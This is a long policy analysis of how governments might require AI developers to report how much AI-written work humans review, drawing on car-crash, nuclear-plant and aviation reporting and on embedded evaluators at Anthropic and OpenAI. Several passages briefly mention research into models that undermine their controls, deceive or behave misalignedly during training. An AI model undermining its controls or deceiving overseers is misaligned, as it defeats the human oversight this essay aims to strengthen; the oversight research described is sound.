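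NHTSA requires a report if an automated driving system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of a crash that met the agency's criteria, such as one in which someone was killed, a pedestrian was struck or an air bag went off. A driver may grab the wheel just before impact, so a rule that covered only cars driving themselves at the moment of the crash could miss crashes the system caused.

Statistics on AI errors need a similar rule. Suppose an agent writes a faulty program, an engineer changes two lines, and the program then fails. A company that attributed each failure to whoever last edited the program would blame the engineer.

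NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment changed only how companies file, and the second took effect in 2023. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) replaced that version on 16 June 2025 and loosened several requirements:

- Companies have five days to report the crashes that they previously had to report within one day, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*.
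- They no longer have to report automated-vehicle crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage, according to the repair-shop association ASA.
- A company need not report a crash that another company has already reported, as FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) explained.

The last change should reduce double counting. NHTSA warns that totals in some of its charts exceed the number of crashes, partly because several companies can report the same crash. But a fall in reports after June 2025 could come from the new rules instead of safer cars. NHTSA keeps data from earlier versions of the order in a separate archive, so readers can at least see that there is a break in the data.

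The order's main weakness is that it doesn't collect mileage. If one company reports 30 crashes and another reports ten, the first may have driven five times as far. NHTSA plans to propose a permanent rule that may require fleet numbers and miles travelled, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. California's old system collected mileage, but the event it counted was less clear-cut than a crash. Anyone collecting figures on escaped defects would need a clear definition of a defect and the number of outputs that could have contained one.

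### Colour bands at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets thresholds that automatically trigger inspections of nuclear power plants. Neither system for cars has such thresholds. The NRC's are part of its Reactor Oversight Process, which in 2000 replaced a system that critics in the industry and elsewhere had called subjective and inconsistent.

Every quarter, plants send the NRC a set of performance indicators. The NRC's *ROP Framework* lists 16 public ones, including unplanned shutdowns, leaks of reactor coolant, emergency drills and workers' exposure to radiation. The NRC rates each indicator green if performance is in the expected range, and white, yellow or red as concern increases.

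The indicator for unplanned "scrams", or rapid reactor shutdowns, for example, is the number of scrams in the past four quarters, which the NRC multiplies by 7,000 and divides by the hours the reactor ran. The 7,000 hours represent a year of operation at 80% of capacity. A result above 3 is white, above 6 yellow and above 25 red. A reactor that ran for 8,000 hours and had three scrams would score 2.6, which is green. A fourth scram would raise the score to 3.5, which is white.

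Inspectors also give their findings a colour, and the NRC combines both kinds of result to decide how closely to oversee the plant. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2025) describes the five levels of oversight.

| Level | What puts a plant there | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything is green | Routine inspections |
| 2 | One or two white results in a broad area such as reactor safety | The plant fixes the problem and inspectors check the fix |
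| 3 | Three white results in a broad area, or one yellow | Further inspections look for the cause, and the plant assesses itself |
| 4 | One red result, several yellow ones, or serious problems that spread or persist | A team inspects the site, and the NRC may issue orders |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | The NRC orders a change to the licence, or suspends or revokes it |

Plants pay for the extra inspections that follow a white result. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, argued in *Reactor Oversight Process* that quarterly ratings would catch a decline sooner than the old system, which rated each reactor about once every two years.

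### How the NRC set the limits

The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that officials set the limits between colours in two ways. For the limit between green and white, they took the worst value each plant had recorded and chose a limit that would have kept about 95% of plants green. They based the higher limits on models of accident risk. Yellow begins where performance would add about one chance in 100,000 a year of damage to the reactor core, and red where it would add one in 10,000.

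A plant would have to scram about once a fortnight to turn red on the scram indicator, because a single scram adds little to the risk of an accident. The NRC couldn't connect some other indicators to accident risk. For example, it gave the indicator for unplanned changes in power only a white band, though it considers such changes an early sign of more serious trouble.

Some limits are based mostly on judgement. In emergency drills, staff practise classifying an accident, notifying the authorities and recommending how to protect the public. Officials estimated a success rate of 96% from inspection reports for 1994 to 1997, counting a task as a success if inspectors had recorded no problem with it. They took the square root of this rate as the standard deviation, 9.7 percentage points, subtracted that from the rate to get about 87%, and rounded up to a limit of 90%.

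The NRC concedes that this "may not be a mathematically rigorous use of the standard deviation". It expected a typical plant to have about 120 opportunities over two years. If each had an independent 96% chance of success, the standard deviation would be about 1.8 points, so a plant could become much worse before it left the green band. But specialists from the NRC, the states and the industry agreed on the limit, and plants knew what would happen if they fell below it. Anyone setting bands for AI review would probably also have to start with judgement.

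A plant could also do well on the drill indicator by coaching the same few people and testing only them. The NRC therefore added an indicator for the share of key emergency staff who take part in drills, with a threshold of 80%. Companies that report how many planted faults their reviewers catch could likewise be required to report what share of their reviewers took the test. Otherwise, a company could get an excellent result by testing only its best reviewers.

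Industry representatives also worried that counting scrams started by hand might make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor that needs it, if one more scram would turn the plant white. The NRC tried a replacement measure for six months but kept the original, because the new one would probably have missed some scrams and been harder to report. Its choice suggests that regulators can't always remove a bad incentive without losing information. Inspectors who look into individual shutdowns can still check whether the operator should have acted earlier.

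### Almost everything is green

From 2001 to 2005, 156 of more than 30,000 indicator results fell outside green, or about one in 200, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006). The average yearly number of such results was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). In June 2025, 91 of the 94 operating reactors were at the lowest level of oversight and the other three were one level higher.

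One explanation is that the plants became safer. Events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60% over 25 years, and scrams, or rapid reactor shutdowns, have been about half as frequent since 2020 as in the programme's first five years. The NRC credits better maintenance and new equipment, among other things.

But the limits also guaranteed that most results would be green from the start, and a plant can be green without being well run. Before the launch, officials tried the indicators on plants whose quality they had already judged. The indicators generally separated the best plants from the worst but were worse at identifying average ones. On the indicator for radioactive releases, only four of 11 poor performers turned white.

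Some serious problems fell outside what the NRC was measuring. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that corrosion had eaten a cavity the size of a pineapple into the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC had to re-examine its whole oversight system, including inspections, to find out how it had missed the corrosion. Four years later, GAO concluded that the system could still be better at spotting early signs of decline.

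Rare warnings can still be useful if somebody acts on them. Between 2001 and 2005, regulators placed 79 of 103 reactors under extra oversight for some period, usually at the mildest level, because of indicators, inspection findings or both. So a review share that stayed green at every AI developer would have some value, but it would be weak evidence that the reviews were good. A regulator would also need inspectors who read some of the work themselves.

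### What happens when inspectors look less

On 25 March 2026, the NRC approved a large cut in routine inspections. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, this cut, earlier changes and proposed changes to security inspections will together reduce inspection hours by 38%. The programme had required about 2,012 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) expected the changes to start in the next inspection cycle.

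The NRC is also ending its separate procedure for verifying the indicators and moving the important parts into other inspections. Its staff had found very few violations through the procedure, and few of those would have changed a plant's level of oversight. Inspectors had also said it took more time than it was worth.

This reasoning is somewhat circular, because good indicators helped to justify fewer inspections, including less checking of the indicators. The NRC's case is stronger because its staff also relied on accident-risk data and at least two inspectors will remain at every site. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) allowed for readjusting inspections if safety declines significantly, but inspectors who spend less time inspecting may take longer to notice a decline.

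NRC inspectors recorded unusually few minor problems in 2020, and the count rose again from 2021 to 2024. The staff attributed the low count to disrupted inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic and the later rise to the recovery. Counts of escaped defects can also fall because people spend less time looking, so an AI company should publish the hours it spent looking for defects beside the number it found.

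Reported counts also depend on how inspectors interpret a definition. The NRC's regional offices used to record very different numbers of minor findings, and the gap peaked in 2013. The agency then gave inspectors guidance and training on when a problem was more than minor, which helped narrow the gap. Rival AI companies applying a new definition of "review" would probably differ more than these government inspectors, who worked from a shared manual.

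Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Oversight Process, a plant that truthfully reports a bad number mostly faces more inspections. The commission generally reserves fines for conduct such as wilfully misreporting information or punishing workers who raise safety concerns. A plant that expects inspectors to find the truth anyway is therefore better off reporting honestly. This incentive is weaker for an individual worker who made a mistake that nobody else saw.

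### Confidential reports in aviation

Aviation has a reporting system for that worker. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an air traffic clearance and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for passing the warning to other airlines.

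The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over receiving the reports. The FAA still pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA runs it and has no power to punish anyone.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant reports what went wrong to NASA. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the person for details. They then remove identifying information from the report and send the part of the form that identifies the reporter back to that person as proof of filing. If the report describes a hazard, NASA can alert the FAA or others who can fix it, without revealing who reported it.

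Reporters also get limited protection from penalties. The FAA may learn of a violation in some other way, such as from radar data, and can still record it. But it won't impose a fine or suspend the person's licence if all of these conditions apply:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unfit for the job
- the FAA hasn't found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years
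- the person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

This is a sensible bargain because it gives a tired pilot who flies at the wrong altitude a good reason to report it, without protecting a pilot who does so deliberately. The FAA can also learn about errors that would otherwise have stayed secret.

### Why the counts are not rates

The reports are voluntary, so the number NASA receives depends on how willing people are to submit them. Suppose an error happens 1,000 times in one year and 800 times in the next, while the share that people report rises from 10% to 20%. Reports would rise from 100 to 160 even though the error became less common. A safety campaign, a new reporting app or a fear of being caught could raise the share of errors that people report.

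Pilots have a particular reason to report mistakes that the FAA might detect, because those are the ones they may need protection for. Two pilots and a controller may also report the same event. NASA warns that nobody can use the database to work out how common a problem is. Once analysts have matched up duplicates, the reports show at most the minimum number of times something happened. Dividing that number by the number of flights wouldn't give the true rate, because nobody knows how many events went unreported.

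The reports can explain why people make mistakes. A regulator who sees the share of work reviewed fall from 60% to 30% can't tell from those figures whether reviewers were overworked, trusted the AI too much or had been told to hurry. A reviewer who could safely write "I approved 40 changes without opening them because the release was due that night" would supply the reason, which the company's own filing is unlikely to include.

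AI regulators would need to keep these voluntary reports separate from compulsory statistics. If a company could satisfy its reporting duty with voluntary reports, it would choose which problems to mention. Reviewers would also stop writing them if they thought the reports would be used as evidence against them. ARI's blueprint would also protect truthful disclosure, but protecting a company that files honest figures wouldn't necessarily protect the employee whose mistake is reflected in them.

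Confidentiality would be harder to maintain in AI than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing the name, date and flight number from a report usually hides who wrote it. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and perhaps a dozen people at a company check a given training run, so their managers might recognise the incident at once. The body receiving the reports might have to hold some back until it had several similar ones, or describe the hazard without describing the incident. Holding reports back would delay warnings, but reviewers probably won't submit reports if they expect to be identified.

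## Cost, secrecy and verification

Requiring companies to report figures on human review could do harm as well as good. Staff might fill in forms instead of reviewing work, rivals might learn a company's research plans, and officials might use the figures against companies they dislike. The public might also wrongly conclude that someone has the work under control.

### The case against compulsory figures

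Some of the extra work would fall on the reviewers. If recording a review took two minutes, an engineer who did 20 reviews a day would lose 40 minutes, enough time for nearly three more 15-minute reviews. Critics of the withdrawn audit metrics raised a similar concern about the burden on smaller firms.

ARI's plan would limit the cost by covering only a handful of rich developers. If the filings took ten full-time employees at $500,000 each per year, the $5 million bill would equal 5% of the training budget of a developer that only just met ARI's $100 million threshold, and 0.1% for one that spent $5 billion. Cost is therefore a weak objection to ARI's plan, but it would be a good reason not to require the same filings from a small hospital.

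Secrecy is a bigger problem for some figures than for others. Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of computing power as highly sensitive, because it shows rivals how much a company has and how productive its research is. They note that in 2024 many leading developers stopped disclosing how much computing power they use for pre-training, the first main stage of training a model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists information about computing and training among the things the company can't share publicly.

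This objection applies directly to ARI's main measure. If the share of computing power that a developer devoted to autonomous work in one category doubled in a quarter, a rival could guess where that developer expected its next gains. The share of AI work that humans review would reveal much less, because knowing that people read 30% of a company's AI-written code doesn't help anyone train a better model.

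Chan and colleagues also rate defect figures as fairly sensitive, but mainly because the figures could expose poor oversight. A company would understandably want to hide poor oversight, but outsiders have an equally good reason to want to know about it. A detailed permission list, by contrast, could show an attacker where a company's defences are weak. A summary such as "AI can't change production code without approval" would carry less risk.

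IFP opposes a legal mandate for these statistics and worries that somebody could misuse new regulatory machinery, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. It also wants policies that don't put cautious companies at a disadvantage, but compulsory reporting could easily do so. A company that counted only careful reviews might report a review share of 30%, while a careless rival counted every click and reported 90%. If customers or politicians punished companies for reporting lower shares, the cautious company would suffer for counting honestly. Fixed definitions and outside checks would reduce this problem but not remove it.

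Honest figures could also be used against a company in court. California sued OpenAI around the time the company announced its outside assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. A low review share would be very useful to a lawyer making that argument. Companies that expect lawsuits will probably want to disclose as little as the law allows.

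False reassurance seems the hardest objection to answer, because a company could file accurate figures on time and still give officials the wrong impression. Hester Peirce raised a version of this objection when she expressed her fear that disclosure rules would create superfluous oversight of AI. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, raised another in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He has seen auditors of large computer systems find real problems in the areas they had time to reach, but he called the rest "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

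ARI argues that nobody would have to rely on the filings alone. Its plan pairs the share of AI work that humans review with a test of whether that oversight is meaningful, and gives the government a permanent team of examiners modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Federal Reserve supervisors saw weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank and still acted too late, so this is only a partial answer. But having no figures can also mislead people, because many will assume that someone is checking the AI's work.

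### Who should see the figures

A company might accept a reporting duty more readily if fewer people saw the results. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra discussed such options in an interview summarised in Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*. She wants AI companies to report, among other figures, the share of code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. If AI mostly wrote 80% of a company's changes and another AI system did most of the reviewing for half of those, the figure would be 40%. Unlike a review share, it would rise as people did less of both the writing and the reviewing.

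Cotra prefers publication to confidential reporting. Researchers are still working out which indicators matter, so she thinks interpreting them will take open scientific discussion. A small agency without enough technical staff would struggle to read the evidence quickly or to convince people when it raised an alarm. She asks how governments could have brought in the necessary measures against COVID-19 if nobody else had seen the data on its spread. Experience with the EU's rules for online platforms supports her view, because independent researchers found the contradictions in the platforms' figures by comparing two public sources.

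A regulator that receives figures in confidence can ask for more detail, see which company has a problem, and question that company before the news reaches investors or rivals. But outsiders can't tell whether the regulator has noticed the problem or acted on it.

Cotra also raised the idea of a neutral body that collects each company's figures and publishes one anonymous total for the industry. She doubts that this would keep companies truly anonymous, because there are so few that people could guess. A total could also hide what people need to know. In the invented example below, three firms report to such a body for two quarters.

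| | Outputs, first quarter | Reviewed | Review share | Outputs, second quarter | Reviewed | Review share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 50,000 | 30,000 | 60% | 60,000 | 42,000 | 70% |
| Firm B | 30,000 | 18,000 | 60% | 30,000 | 21,000 | 70% |
| Firm C | 20,000 | 12,000 | 60% | 20,000 | 3,000 | 15% |
| Total | 100,000 | 60,000 | 60% | 110,000 | 66,000 | 60% |

The published review share is 60% in both quarters, although people at Firm C have nearly stopped checking. The median firm's share would be more misleading, because it rises from 60% to 70%.

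The total hides Firm C's figures from the public better than from its rivals. Firm A can subtract its own numbers and find that the other two firms together reviewed 24,000 of 50,000 outputs, or 48%, down from 60%, so at least one of them is reviewing less than half of its AI's work. If Firm B also published its own counts to impress customers, Firm A could work out Firm C's figures exactly.

The neutral body could publish the lowest share beside the total. Readers would see 15% and know that something had gone wrong at one of the firms. Firms A and B would then have a strong reason to publish their own figures to show that the 15% was not theirs, which would expose Firm C. That might be good for the public, but Firm C would be unlikely to take part on those terms. It might be better for the body to publish only the total and privately give a regulator the name of any firm whose share had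 collapsed.

### ARI's rules on secrecy and penalties

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that the regulator receive the full filings and protect them with security that matches their sensitivity. Trade secrets and other proprietary information in the filings would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which normally lets anyone request federal records. The public would see only combined figures and developers' summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight. ARI considers this category less commercially sensitive than the others and more useful to the public.

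It isn't clear how much the public would learn about human review from these summaries. If the category covers all oversight of AI research, a summary might include the company's overall review share. If it covers only research about safety and oversight, the public could learn that people carefully check the safety team's experiments, but not whether anyone reviews changes to the code that trains the next model. The regulator should adopt the broader reading, since review shares are among the figures least useful to a competitor.

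If a filing raised concerns, the regulator could do the examination itself or send an accredited outside organisation with secure access to the developer's internal records. In the invented example, the regulator would see Firm C's 15% directly and could ask for the logs behind it. Developers would have to keep those records even if no one had asked for them.

ARI would penalise developers that knowingly made false statements or failed to keep the required records. It would protect developers that found and corrected their own errors in good faith, and would never penalise a developer solely for a truthful disclosure. This should encourage honesty, as confidential reporting does for pilots, although the regulator would know which company had filed each report.

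The word "alone" limits ARI's protection, because the results of an examination could still lead to stricter reporting duties and count as evidence that a developer had broken its own safety framework. If Firm C's framework had promised that people would review half of its AI's work, the company might face a penalty for breaking that promise. This is reasonable, since otherwise any company could escape punishment by confessing. But it gives developers a reason to promise very little, which is partly why ARI also wants federal minimum standards for the frameworks. The protection also wouldn't stop a state from suing, since complying with the federal rules would give a developer no immunity under state law.

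It would be difficult to prove that a company knew its figures were false. A developer that counted clicks as reviews could say it had understood the definition that way. It would be easier to penalise a developer for missing records, because an examiner can see that the logs aren't there without proving what anybody believed.

Confidentiality doesn't protect a company from the officials who read its filings. ARI tries to limit misuse by tying the government's powers to criteria in the law. For example, senior officials could order a developer to halt dangerous work in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. An official could still do a company serious damage in that time. To extend the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and a low review share would rarely be enough by itself.

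### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Penalties for false figures don't help much when a figure is accurate but is weak evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, for example, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

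The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 respondents put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could have reported that they all thought it unlikely.

Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had changed their minds on reflection. METR worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

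The survey's wording may also have nudged people towards low answers. Employees read that their responses would be a main input in deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and either an option for chances below 1% or a blank where people could enter any percentage. The same advice would apply to surveys of how carefully engineers review AI's work.

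METR also thought Anthropic had set itself too easy a test. AI could speed up AI development enormously without fully automating it, for example by doing all the engineering and running every experiment while people only chose the direction of research.

Anthropic also made a mistake in its account of the survey. It wrote that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR called the miscount a significant issue in its original review, then published an updated version without that criticism because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

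METR accepted the low estimate of risk because of evidence from outside the original report, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research during months of public use. It would probably have disagreed with the estimate if it had only had the original report. An official who received the same material in a confidential filing might not have had the other evidence.

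The terms of the review let Anthropic veto its publication. To its credit, Anthropic let METR publish the criticism without redactions, but readers can't count on a company doing so every time. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information. A company can also have a way to request outside scrutiny and not use it. Discussing the company's August 2026 report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have asked for an external review but hadn't.

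### What a verifier would need to see

If a developer claimed that people reviewed 60% of the 100,000 outputs its AI produced in a quarter, a verifier who saw only a summary could check little more than the arithmetic. The table lists what a fuller check would require.

| What to establish | What the verifier would need | What could otherwise go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The list of outputs is complete | Logs from every system that runs agents, and computing records to compare them with | The company omits a tool whose output nobody reviews |
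| Someone examined each output that counts as reviewed | Records of who opened it, for how long, and what they changed | Unread approvals count as reviews |
| Reviewers were free to do the job properly | Private interviews with reviewers whom the verifier picks, and internal messages | Managers tell people to approve everything before a deadline |
| Reviewers notice errors | Permission to plant faulty work safely | People look carefully and still miss the faults |
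| Readers get an honest account | The right to publish a finding and say what the company withheld | The company suppresses a bad result |

The verifier could estimate the review share to within about five percentage points by checking a random sample of 400 of the 100,000 outputs. If each output took 15 minutes to check, the sample would take 100 hours, or just over two working days for a team of six.

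This partly answers Krell, who doubted that METR's six-person team at Anthropic could audit a leading AI company. A small team can confirm a review share by checking a random sample from the whole list, whereas the auditors he described looked only where they had time to. But his doubt is justified for rare problems. If reviewers approved one disastrous change in 100,000, a sample of 400 would have a 0.4% chance of including it.

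A random sample can also mislead if it is drawn from an incomplete list. Suppose the developer's agents produced another 50,000 outputs on a platform left off the list, and nobody reviewed any of them. The true review share would be 40%, but the sample would appear to confirm 60%. Computing records would help to expose the omission, since agents can't run without using computing power.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has proposed an approach that would suit this kind of check. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes evaluators who work inside a company and try to verify or falsify the company's specific safety claims. A claim such as "People reviewed 60% of our AI's code changes last quarter" is a good candidate because it is precise enough to be proven false. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds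 that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on its models. Evaluators who see only the models would miss those risks.

### What access the outside evaluators have

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to employees'. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team this access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. An employee can usually look up who reviewed a piece of code and ask that person about it, so METR could probably check a reported figure for the share of AI work that humans review at Anthropic. The public might still not see the evidence, because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment.

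Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, but it will pay Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties. Under ARI's plan, developers would pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Verifiers would then have less to lose by displeasing a developer, though the rules wouldn't guarantee tough evaluations.

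OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as partners. The announced projects mostly concern how models behave and whether tests and automated monitors catch misbehaviour.

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors.
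- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how well the company's own alignment tests capture things like deception.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

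These projects are useful, but none is designed to measure how much of the agents' work people read. METR's test of monitoring comes closest. It could show whether OpenAI's systems flag dangerous actions, but not whether anyone reviews the far larger volume of work that the systems don't flag.

The access rules would also make it hard to confirm a company's figure for how much AI work humans review. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI chooses which employees it may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If OpenAI also chose which reviewers a verifier could interview, it could pick only the careful ones. OpenAI may also withhold information for security, feasibility or intellectual property reasons, but it has agreed not to do so just because the information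 looks bad.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticised the programme in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages might be the best evidence of why reviewers had stopped reading the work. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

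Suppose an engineer told Apollo that her team approved AI-written changes without opening them. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, perhaps from review logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. This is a real safeguard, but readers might not be able to tell what OpenAI had refused to confirm.

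Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because the partners are credible and OpenAI brought them in voluntarily, but he argued that it falls well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. For statistics on human review, OpenAI could close much of that gap without opening all its systems. It could publish the share of one research team's AI work that humans review, then let METR draw a random sample from the team's logs and interview the people who reviewed the sampled work.

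## What level of delegation or review should raise concern

None of the main proposals sets a numerical threshold for concern. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would make developers report their review share every quarter, but it doesn't specify what share would be too low. Chan and colleagues set no cut-off for their metrics and leave open whether governments should require a minimum level of human involvement. CSET's indicators include how often people review AI's work or intervene in it, but they have no threshold either. Washington's law on health insurance comes closest to setting one, since it implies that a qualified person should review 100% of AI-assisted refusals.

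This caution is understandable, because nobody has good data on how review shares relate to harm. But a regulator who receives a report of a 30% review share still has to decide whether to act. The regulator could base that decision on a fixed floor, a rate of change, a combination of indicators, or a threshold for what AI can do or how much it speeds up research.

The invented firm from the first section is a useful test case. From one quarter to the next, the number of code changes its AI made rose from 10,000 to 40,000, the share reviewed by humans fell from 60% to 30%, and the average review time fell from 30 minutes to 15.

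### A fixed floor

If a regulator required the review share to stay above 50%, the firm would pass in the first quarter and fail in the second. With a floor of 25%, it would pass in both, so the result depends largely on where the regulator sets the floor.

One way to choose the number is to work backwards from the errors that the regulator will tolerate. Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that contain an error before review, *c* the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, and *t* the share of finished outputs that may still contain one. If people pick outputs at random, they must review at least this share:

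*s* = (1 − *t*/*e*) / *c*

The table applies the formula to a regulator who tolerates errors in 3% of finished outputs. As in the first section, a 30-minute review catches 80% of errors and a 15-minute review catches 60%.

| Outputs with an error before review | Share to review for 30 minutes | Share to review for 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 4% | 31% | 42% |
| 5% | 50% | 67% |
| 8% | 78% | Over 100% |

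The invented firm's AI makes an error in 5% of its changes. In the first quarter, the firm needed to review 50% of the changes and reviewed 60%. In the second quarter, its reviews were shorter, so it needed to review 67%, but it reviewed only 30%. If the error rate were 8%, a firm that spent 15 minutes reviewing each change would still let too many errors through, so it would have to review more carefully or delegate less.

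A single minimum review rate for all firms is hard to defend. Requiring humans to review 50% of AI work would be needlessly strict for a firm whose AI has a 3% error rate and too lax for one whose AI has an 8% error rate. A firm could also meet the minimum by reviewing more superficially.

Minimum levels of human review make more sense for a few kinds of work in which one error could do serious harm. For example, a regulator could require a person to examine every AI decision to start a large training run or release a model. This rule would cover few decisions, and the regulator wouldn't need to estimate an error rate before setting it.

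### A rate of change

A trigger based on change avoids having to find the right level, because it compares a firm with its own past. The main example is the material-change filing, though ARI doesn't define "material".

A regulator might define a worrying drop as a fall in the review share, within one quarter, of more than ten percentage points or of more than 25% of its previous value. The invented firm would meet both definitions, since its share fell from 60% to 30%. A firm that went from 8% to 4% would meet only the second, because its share halved but fell by only four points.

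ARI's wording may also let a developer delay reporting a fall in human review. The filing would cover gains in research automation and any responses they trigger under the developer's safety framework. Suppose the firm's AI had made 10,000 changes in both quarters, but people reviewed 6,000 of them in the first and 3,000 in the second. The review share would still have halved, but the developer could argue that automation hadn't increased, so it had nothing to report before its next quarterly filing. The regulator could prevent this by stating that a large fall in review is itself a material change.

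A gradual decline is harder to detect. If the share fell by two points a month, it would go from 60% to zero in two and a half years without falling more than six points in any quarter. Comparing each month with a fixed baseline would help. With a baseline of 60% and a limit of ten points, the trigger would fire in the sixth month.

A trigger based on changes in a firm's review rate would never flag a firm that has always reviewed 5% of its AI's work. The regulator would first have to ask each firm to justify its starting level.

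### A combination of indicators

Chan and colleagues suggest that increases in two of their metrics would be more worrying together than apart. If AI played a larger part in high-stakes decisions while its research outputs also contained more defects, that "could raise significant concerns". Pairing the metrics is sensible because either increase alone might be acceptable. A company might reasonably rely more on AI that was getting more reliable, or tolerate more defects in routine code while people still made the important decisions. It would be much harder to justify relying more on AI whose work was getting worse. The paper doesn't specify how large either increase would have to be to raise concern.

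The figures for the invented firm don't cover high-stakes decisions, so nobody could apply the whole test to it. The firm would meet the half about defects if it counted missed errors, which rose from 2.6% to 4.1% of all changes, but not if it counted only the errors caught per hundred reviews. The trigger would therefore work only if somebody audited finished changes, including those nobody had reviewed.

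A regulator could build a similar trigger from figures the firm already has. It might apply if the volume of delegated work grew by at least half while review time per change fell by at least half. The firm would easily meet both conditions, because its volume quadrupled and its review time per change fell from 18 minutes to 4.5.

Requiring two signals reduces false alarms but also means missing more real problems. Suppose each indicator gives a false alarm in 10% of quarters and catches 80% of real problems, independently of the other. A trigger that required both would give a false alarm in only 1% of quarters but would catch only 64% of the problems. Regulators should probably accept that trade for a drastic measure such as halting work, but not for a request for an explanation.

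### Anthropic's twofold acceleration

Developers' own safety policies mostly use triggers unrelated to review. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, applied two tests to the risk from automated research. One was whether the company had seen a "sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of its AI progress. The other was whether the model was close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, especially relatively senior ones. Anthropic answered no to both, as it had for Claude Opus 5 in July.

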